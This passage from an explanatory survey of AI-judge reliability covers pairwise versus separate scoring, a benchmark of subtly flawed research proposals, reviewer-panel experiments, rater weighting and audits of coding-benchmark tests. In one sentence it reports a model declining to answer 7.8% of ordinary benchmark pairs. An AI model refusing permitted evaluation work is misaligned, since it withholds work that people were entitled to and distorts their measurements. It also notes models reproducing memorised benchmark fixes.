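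*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether comparing answers or scoring them separately works better depends on the material. On ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a public set of questions with human preferences, GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time when it compared answers and 52% when it scored them separately. Ties may explain part of this difference, because two answers can easily get the same score. On 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but failed to follow the instruction, separate scoring was more accurate for all five models tested both ways. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, was right 78% of the time when scoring and 68% when comparing.

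Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the model correctly described the weakness of the worse answer but gave it too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how much irrelevant features sway model judges. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by scoring each answer separately. The judges were two small and two larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers showed them every pair in both orders and combined the results, so swapping the order doesn't remove the bias toward these styles.

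A low reversal rate could also mean that a judge is insensitive, since a judge that gives every answer the same score never reverses its judgment. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, and produced some answers that followed all three and others that broke one or more. When they made the answers that broke instructions more assertive, the larger judges' accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially if the answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed when the judges scored each answer separately.

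When both answers obeyed every instruction, judges who scored them separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. Training on such choices would teach a model to adopt whatever style the judge preferred.

Comparisons can also be circular. Tripathi and colleagues found that a larger Llama judge preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in about 8% of cases, and a smaller one in 11%. A reward model that gives each output a single score can't reproduce a cycle, so it has to treat part of the cycle as noise.

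Comparison by AI models may favour the wrong features of research papers too. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) describes a system that ranks conference papers through many comparisons. The system identified high-impact papers much better than AI ratings did. But its selections covered less novel topics than the papers human reviewers accepted, and came from a smaller group of prestigious institutions. The study found these differences by comparing the selections with human choices rather than with AI ratings, so they don't show that comparison caused the preferences.

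### Comparing sound and flawed research proposals

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise a planted error by comparison. The team behind it includes researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The benchmark contains 1,858 pairs of short proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other has almost the same text but with a flaw in the method.

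The researchers started with papers that three large machine-learning conferences had selected for oral or spotlight presentation. An AI model extracted the details of one experiment from each paper, wrote them up as a proposal, planned a flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. Further model calls checked that the original proposal matched the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw without seeing the paper, and that the wording didn't give it away. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or about 20 words.

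About a fifth of the flaws are confounds, where the experiment changes a second factor along with the one it is supposed to test, so nobody can tell which caused the result. In other proposals, one method gets more tuning than the other, the metric doesn't fit the claim, or test data leaks into training.

Each model saw every pair of proposals in both orders and chose the one it considered sounder each time. The main score gives credit only if the model chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs in at least one order.

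The order mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair it got right in only one order counts as half in the first figure and not at all in the second, so reversing the order must have changed its verdict on about 46% of pairs. It was wrong in both orders on only about 11%.

When a model got only one order right, it was usually the order with the original proposal first. A preference for the first option would produce the same pattern, so Ebadian and colleagues had another model check the reasoning behind 8,781 choices that were right in only one order. In about 86% of these cases, the model making the choice had identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered, so most of the choices were more than lucky guesses. They have no clear explanation for the order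 effect, but they suspect that reading the flawed proposal first distorts a model's view of the original.

As in Jeong and colleagues' study, models often identified the relevant problem even when they chose the flawed proposal. Some chose the flawed version because it was more specific or more open about what it did. One model pointed out that the captions in the flawed design leaked a little information into training, but chose that design because the proposal disclosed the leak. Others treated common practice in the field as evidence that a method was sound. One model criticised an exclusion rule when the original proposal came first, but praised it when the original came second.

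In tests on 896 hard pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided many of these errors when prompts directed their attention towards flaws. Telling the models that one proposal contained a flaw improved their scores, and naming the type of flaw improved them further. Giving them separate reviews of the two proposals also helped, even without any hint that one had been altered.

The 77.9% would probably have been higher if the researchers hadn't removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. The labels also contain some mistakes. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 items, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's items are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). Among the reviewed items that three of the strongest models all missed, only 66% were valid, so some of the models' apparent failures may have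 been reasonable answers.

The matched pairs, however, make the task easier than reviewing a real proposal. The models can look for the passage that differs and only have to decide which version is worse. Reviewers normally have no sound version to compare against, and in a full paper they also have to find the flaw among thousands of words.

Before they learned which proposal was the original, the human reviewers picked it 59% of the time, even though the interface highlighted the differences. The researchers warn that this is not a measure of human performance, because the sample contained a disproportionate number of hard pairs, the reviewers could answer "unclear", and their main job was to assess the flaw afterwards. The result does suggest that the pairs are hard for people too.

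### Scoring the same proposals alone

Ebadian and colleagues also had models score proposals one at a time, from 0 to 100, for 1,000 of the pairs. They averaged three scores for each proposal and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, as in a single comparison.

Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when scoring than when comparing. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6 lost the least accuracy, which makes sense because it had one of the strongest order effects and scoring proposals separately removes them. Averaging three scores per proposal gave scoring an advantage over single comparisons, so the gap might have been larger with one score per proposal. Whether a model got a pair right by scoring correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with whether it got the pair right by comparing.

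Even this test is easier than giving an absolute verdict. If a model gives the original proposal 81 and the flawed version 80, the pair counts as correct. But the scoring instructions describe anything from 70 to 89 as sound, so a reviewer who saw only the flawed version and gave it 80 would have judged it sound.

These results are compatible with those of Jeong and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues, who found that comparison made model judges worse on certain pairs. In those pairs, the worse answer had an attractive style, and a judge could see that it broke an instruction without looking at the other answer. In Tampered ML, the two proposals share almost all their text, and the main difference between them is the flaw. Comparison seems to draw a judge's attention to whatever differs between two items, which helps the judge notice an error but can also lead it to favor a worse answer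 for its style.

Two independent answers from a chatbot usually differ in both their errors and their style, and whether comparison helps depends on which difference is more noticeable. A developer can make errors stand out by pairing answers that are similar in length, tone and layout. It also helps to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

### When a comparison is not enough

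Training mainly requires ranking outputs correctly, and pairwise comparison often does this more accurately and quickly than absolute grading. But deciding whether a proposal is sound enough to fund or an answer is safe enough to release also requires a threshold, which comparing it with another output doesn't provide. Comparison also can't reveal a flaw that both outputs share.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, show that how well a model ranks papers can differ from how well it sets a threshold. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. In one method, the model scored each paper out of ten. In another, it compared papers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Both methods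 ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with human scores of 0.42 for scoring and 0.41 for comparison.

They then counted any paper scoring below 6 out of 10 as rejected. Direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%. Direct scoring rejected so few because the model gave 97% of papers a score between 6 and 8.

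Comparison did better here largely because of how the researchers converted its results. Elo ratings have no natural pass mark, so the researchers stretched them to fill the range from 1 to 10, which pushed many papers below six. They repeated the test on 11,513 submissions and adjusted each method's pass mark to reject 59.5% of papers, the share that human reviewers scored below six. Direct scoring then agreed with the human verdicts slightly better than comparison, with about a quarter as many model calls. Agreement was still poor for both methods, and neither was as accurate as rejecting every paper. The researchers used the human scores to set the pass marks, so a developer without such scores would have to estimate the marks.

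Pairwise comparisons can provide some absolute information if raters are allowed to reject both outputs. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare drafts of literature reviews. Raters could choose either draft, a tie or "Both Bad". The main result, that AI systems won 23% of contests against human drafts, excludes ties and "Both Bad" votes. But the published data includes the "Both Bad" votes, so other researchers can count how often raters found neither draft acceptable.

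Examples with known scores can also give a judge a standard if they cover enough of the scale. Huang and Zhou showed the model three similar papers and their scores before it rated each submission. Its ratings became even more generous, exceeding the human scores by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 without the examples. The researchers think this happened mainly because the examples covered too little of the scale.

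Jeong and colleagues combined the two methods by having a model assess each answer separately before comparing them. On the pairs with a misleadingly attractive answer, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68% to 78%, the same accuracy as separate scoring. On ordinary pairs, its accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. The method needs an extra model call for each answer, but the separate assessments can reveal faults that both answers share.

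## Studies of panels: what more raters add

The studies of comparison and scoring mostly tested one judge at a time, but editors and developers can ask several people about the same item. In theory, adding raters helps a lot when they make independent mistakes and much less when they make the same ones. Experiments with real panels give some idea of which case is more common.

### Two committees for the same paper

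The NeurIPS conference has tested its own reviewing twice. In 2014, its chairs randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and gave each to two separate committees. Each committee had at least three reviewers for the paper and an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* gives a plausible range of a little under 40% to a little over 60%.

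Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, when they chaired the conference, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The two committees, who didn't know about the experiment, disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. On average, a committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35% of papers and rejected 77% of each other's choices.

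In the 23% figure, 118 papers count as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 27%. But some authors replied only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have made the two committees disagree more.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, since NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions and many fall near the acceptance threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 of the papers. The chair said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%.

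In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers under this exception. The exception let the organisers act on a flaw that only one committee had reported, which a majority vote might have ignored.

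Agreement within a committee was also a poor guide to what another committee would decide. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A developer who treats the unanimous verdict of three raters as the truth will sometimes get the opposite verdict from three others.

We can use the committees' scores to estimate how much larger panels would help. Before any discussion, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. If each committee had k times as many reviewers of the same kind, a standard result called the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a new correlation of

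kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the original 0.575. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the correlation to 0.73, and doubling it again would raise it to 0.84. Reaching 0.9 would take about 20 reviewers per committee. The simulation in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* also found diminishing returns. Discussion helped even less than extra reviewers would have, since the correlation after it was 0.586.

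Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* also compared the 2014 scores with how often the papers were later cited. It found no significant correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

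### Crowds, experts and simple labels

Panels do better on small tasks with clear questions. In 2008, Snow and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five language tasks, including recognising emotions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to the summary in *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015), on the emotion task, the combined answers of four non-experts were about as good as an expert's, and 7,000 labels cost two dollars.

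*Investigating Correlations of Inter-coder Agreement and Machine Annotation Performance* (2019) adds that Snow and colleagues also trained classifiers on both kinds of label, and that those trained on non-expert labels performed better. The researchers attributed this to the variety of people who gave the labels. One expert's quirks affect all of that expert's labels, whereas the quirks of many people partly cancel out. The survey also describes Nowak and Rüger's study of image labels, which found that experts agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, but that majority voting removed much of the crowd's noise.

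More raters added little in a study closer to error detection. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), people marked factual mistakes in text that a computer had written from data. The researchers accepted only candidates who found at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. Using five people per text instead of three hardly changed the results and cost much more. Careful selection may explain why, because if three people each independently find 70% of the errors, together they miss fewer than 3%, which leaves very little for a fourth and fifth to find.

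### Weighting raters with the Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers, and to weight the raters' answers accordingly.

Suppose three raters each judge whether several thousand AI answers are correct. Half of the answers are correct, the raters make independent mistakes, and they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. A developer who doesn't know which rater is best can still see how often each pair agrees. The best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of the answers, while the two weaker raters agree with each other on 52%. If all three do better than chance, and each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, only accuracies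 of 90%, 60% and 60% produce these agreement rates.

The method finds such accuracies by repeated estimation:

1. Take a majority vote on each item as a provisional answer. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes this as the natural and common starting point.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often that rater is right.
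3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates almost stop changing, then choose the most probable answer for each item.

Suppose the best rater calls an answer correct and the other two call it incorrect. The best rater is right 90% of the time, so that vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other two are each right 60% of the time, so each of their votes divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. When step 2 is repeated, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an incorrect one.

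This example uses a simplified version of the method with one accuracy figure per rater, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the homogeneous Dawid-Skene model. The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each true answer. The table matters for error detection because a rater who misses most errors may still raise few false alarms.

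In the earlier example, five reviewers each report 29% of the errors and 5% of the sound passages, and a tenth of the passages contain an error. Each report multiplies the odds of an error by 0.29/0.05, or 5.8, while each reviewer's silence multiplies them by 0.71/0.95, or about 0.75. If two reviewers report a passage and three don't, the probability of an error is 61%. The weighted rule therefore accepts two reports out of five, while a majority vote requires three. The weighted rule finds 45% of the errors with 69% precision, compared with 15% of the errors and 94% precision for the majority vote. With only one report, the probability of an error is 17%, which may still justify a second look.

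The method depends on the same independence assumption as majority voting. If most raters share a misconception, it will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give less weight to the one who is right. It also assumes, as *SURF* (2020) explains, that a rater's errors depend on the true label and not on the particular item. It therefore cannot represent an answer that misleads nearly everyone. *SkillAggregation* (2024) applies the method to AI judges, for which shared misconceptions may be a bigger problem.

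### How many raters AI projects use

Weighting raters in this way requires several labels for at least some items, and public data often doesn't show how many people judged each item. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the RLHF datasets available for analysis typically contain a request, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred answer.

The number of raters per item is better documented for some datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses two public collections of human preferences, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five). Older projects for training language software used similar numbers of raters. Five people labelled each of 20,000 program comments for *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019), at five cents a label.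 At least three labelled each of 5,000 medical abstracts for *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018). We can't infer from these figures how many raters AI companies use for their private training data.

Collecting several labels per item also shows where raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* classifies about 39% of MultiPref pairs as diverging preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that such disagreement can come from an ambiguous request or a difference in values. A majority vote or a Dawid-Skene estimate assumes that one answer is right and that raters who disagree with it are mistaken. That assumption is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but much less so when they are judging the tone of a condolence letter.

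### Human and AI reviews of 82 papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member of a panel contributes. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences.

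The human criticisms came from the journals' published first-round reviews, with up to three reviewers per paper. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the same early versions of the papers. The models could read supplementary files, run code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites. Each model could raise at most five points per paper.

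A scientist from the relevant field first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages across papers.

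| Reviewer | Correct | Significance, 0 to 2 | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a larger share of fully positive points than the top-rated human, a statistically significant difference. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on this measure. But all three models had a larger share of incorrect points than the top-rated human. For example, one of Claude Opus 4.5's points was that an air-quality paper had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. The scientists often reported errors of this kind in the AI reviews,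 though their most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of normal practice in a field.

Despite its 60.0%, GPT-5.2 received fewer fully positive ratings across the study than the top-rated humans, 259 compared with 544. The researchers told the models to report only their most significant points, while human reviewers also listed small ones, which lowered the humans' average. The scientists could also easily recognize the AI reviews, because they had quotations under each claim. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human about 49% of the time.

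The scientists' judgements were also uncertain. For 27 papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms. The two agreed 86% of the time on correctness but only 60% on significance. The 86% is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because most criticisms were correct and two people who always said "correct" would agree every time.

### How much the reviewers overlapped

Kim and colleagues then checked how often different reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms, tested it on 164 pairs with known answers, and adjusted the results for its error rate. Criticisms from two human reviewers matched in 3.1% of pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 3.4% according to its detailed analysis (95% confidence interval 0% to 7.7%). Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in about 21.0% of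 pairs.

These are percentages of pairs, so they make the overlap look smaller than it is. If two reviewers raise ten points each and have three in common, only 3% of the 100 possible pairs match, but 30% of each reviewer's points do. In the study, 25.8% of a human reviewer's points matched a criticism by another human reviewer.

Review length also affects the comparison between people and AI models. If the two reviewers raised five points each and still shared 30% of them, the share of matching pairs would double to 6%. Human reviews averaged 8.8 points and AI reviews 4.2, so length alone could account for about a factor of two in the sixfold gap. The rest of the gap suggests that AI reviewers do repeat each other more, even though the three models came from different companies. Testing whether they also miss the same errors would require material with known errors.

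Of the AI reviewers' points, 26.0% matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched points correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI points that did match a human one, although fewer of the unmatched points were highly significant.

### What another human or another model adds

Human reviewers raise mostly different points, so a second one is valuable. Extra AI reviewers add less. One AI reviewer covered 26.9% of a human reviewer's points, and three together covered 46.3%. If each model had an independent 26.9% chance of raising each point, three would have covered 61%.

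Kim and colleagues also simulated panels using the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews. They counted the points that only one panel member raised, and how many of those were fully positive.

| Panel | Points per paper | Raised by one member only | Raised by one member only and fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
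| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one person with one model did not lower the last measure and gave the authors fewer points to read. Replacing all three people cut the measure by more than half. Part of that drop came from the limit of five points per AI reviewer, which meant that three could list at most 15 in total. When the researchers later raised the limit from five to fifteen for GPT-5.4, the share of the best human points that also appeared in its review rose from 27% to 42%. A longer review from one model may therefore supply some of what a second model would add.

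The count of unique human points is probably too low. In tests, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched about 3% of unrelated pairs, and each point in a three-human panel had about 17 others it could be matched with by mistake. The real advantage of human panels may therefore be larger than the table shows.

### Why overlap is not a detection rate

The 25.8% overlap between human reviewers is close to the 29% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found in their first paper, but the two are different measurements. If two reviewers searched independently for the same list of errors, and all the errors were equally easy to find, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also raised would estimate the other's detection rate. Ecologists make a similar inference when they estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and seeing what share of a second catch has marks.

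Reviewers of real papers look for different things. Editors often choose them for different expertise, and many of their points aren't about errors. One reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study asked whether the authors would recommend combining their method with certain other techniques in quantum chemistry. A reviewer who didn't ask this hadn't missed an error. Such differences in interest make overlap lower than the detection rate, while differences in how visible errors are raise it, because two reviewers will both find the obvious errors and miss the obscure ones.

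Part of the low overlap seems to come from minor or optional points. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the fully positive human points, compared with 26.9% of all human points. But reviewers can also overlap very little when they answer the same question. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. Since nobody had a list of the papers that deserved flagging, we can't tell from the overlap whether the committees missed real problems or had different standards.

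## Audits of executable tests and proof checkers

In the studies so far, raters, whether human or AI, had to notice an error to report it. Developers can often avoid this requirement for code and mathematics by using an executable verifier to run the model's program or check its solution. The result, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, serves as the training reward in place of a reward model's score. A program that returns the wrong total fails even if the code looks convincing and nobody reads it.

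The verifier checks every output the same way, but it relies on tests and reference answers written by people and, increasingly, by AI models. In 2025 and 2026, several teams re-examined the tests in well-known benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems for comparing models, and found many mistakes. AI companies' private training tests may be better or worse, but they are just as hard to write.

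### What a pass guarantees

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, uses such tests. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that the model gets the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and that its program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. A program that passes gives the expected results on the tested inputs but could still be wrong on others.

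An answer check compares a final answer with a stored one. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this method. Its answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). A match is therefore good evidence that the model did some real work, but the reasoning may still contain mistakes or skip the difficult part. Epoch AI reports in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently helped by a shortcut it found in a 2011 preprint.

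A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or from results it has already checked. A Lean proof can therefore establish a claim for every even number, whereas testing the claim up to a million leaves larger numbers unchecked. Unless Lean itself has a bug, any formal statement it accepts as proven follows from the axioms. But Lean can't check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

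### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval originally had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) increased this to 764 in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem, then used a program to generate many more by making small changes, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. They ran each model's code and a reference solution on the same inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure.

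One exercise asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements correctly but then converted them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The order happened to come out right on the original test inputs, so the program passed. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the extended tests, and almost all other models' scores fell too. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

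How far a developer can trust a pass depends on two things. The base rate, b, is the share of the model's programs that are correct, and the false-accept rate, f, is the share of its wrong programs that pass. If the tests accept every correct program, then

share of accepted programs that are correct = b / (b + f(1 − b))

Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, the tests accept those 80 and two of the 20 wrong ones, so 98% of accepted programs are correct. If only ten are correct, the tests accept those ten and nine of the 90 wrong ones, and the share drops to 53%. If only one is correct, it drops to 9%. The same tests can therefore give good feedback on easy problems but very poor feedback on problems the model rarely solves.

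In practice, f also depends on the model. If we treat the extended tests as the truth, we can calculate f from Liu and colleagues' results for models that wrote one program per problem.

| Model | Correct programs (base rate) | Wrong programs that passed the original tests | Accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% | 51% | 86% |
| ChatGPT | 63% | 27% | 87% |
| StarCoder (15B) | 29% | 7% | 86% |
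| CodeGen (2B) | 21% | 5% | 85% |

The original tests accepted about half of GPT-4's wrong programs but only a twentieth of those from CodeGen, a much weaker model. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that a short list of tests leaves out. Stronger models also wrote fewer wrong programs, which nearly offset the higher acceptance rate, so about 85% of accepted programs were correct for every model. Test results would be least reliable when a strong model works on problems that are too hard for it, because most of its programs would then be wrong in ways that are difficult to catch.

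Repeated attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass. If a model can't solve a problem, but each of its wrong programs has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The results for HumanEval fit this pattern. When Liu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts passed, the largest drop from the original score was 19% with one attempt, 25% with ten and 29% with a hundred.

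### Patches for real software

SWE-bench is a harder benchmark, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. The model writes a patch (a set of edits to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. OpenAI hired software engineers to remove unsuitable tasks, and in 2024 it published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

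SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches from three AI systems, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' fix. About 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix.

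A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. In one issue, a geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. One system's patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so the library would then accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

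*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gives a higher estimate. It used stronger tests to recheck 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems and rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The team first added tests for lines of code that the original tests never ran. Running a line doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a mistake in it, so they also had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to reject them. This is a form of seeded-error experiment, but the researchers could repair the checker each time it missed an error.

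Some of those 2,184 patches may be acceptable, though. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, 25 patches fail because they don't convert a database password to text before passing it on, which causes an error if the password is a number. The human fix converts it, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. The team tried to loosen tests that were tied too closely to the human fix, but relied on AI models to identify those tests. Wang and colleagues counted only patches that a person considered certainly wrong, and they studied different systems, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

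Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one software projects use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from three SWE-bench projects without knowing who or what had written each one. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

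That estimate already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who would have accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. Similarly, the NeurIPS committees rejected about half of each other's choices. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and the AI systems couldn't revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally can. The systems also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

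### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked any fault they found. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138.

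The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One issue requested that a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three issues, but the model saw a description of only one.

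The 138 problems weren't a random sample, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be others among the problems that o3 solved. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That sample is small, and it included patches from older models, whose failures were probably more often due to real mistakes. As models make fewer mistakes, faulty tests should account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

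A model can pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Unfair tests therefore reward a model that remembers the project's history and may fail one that solves the problem in its own way.

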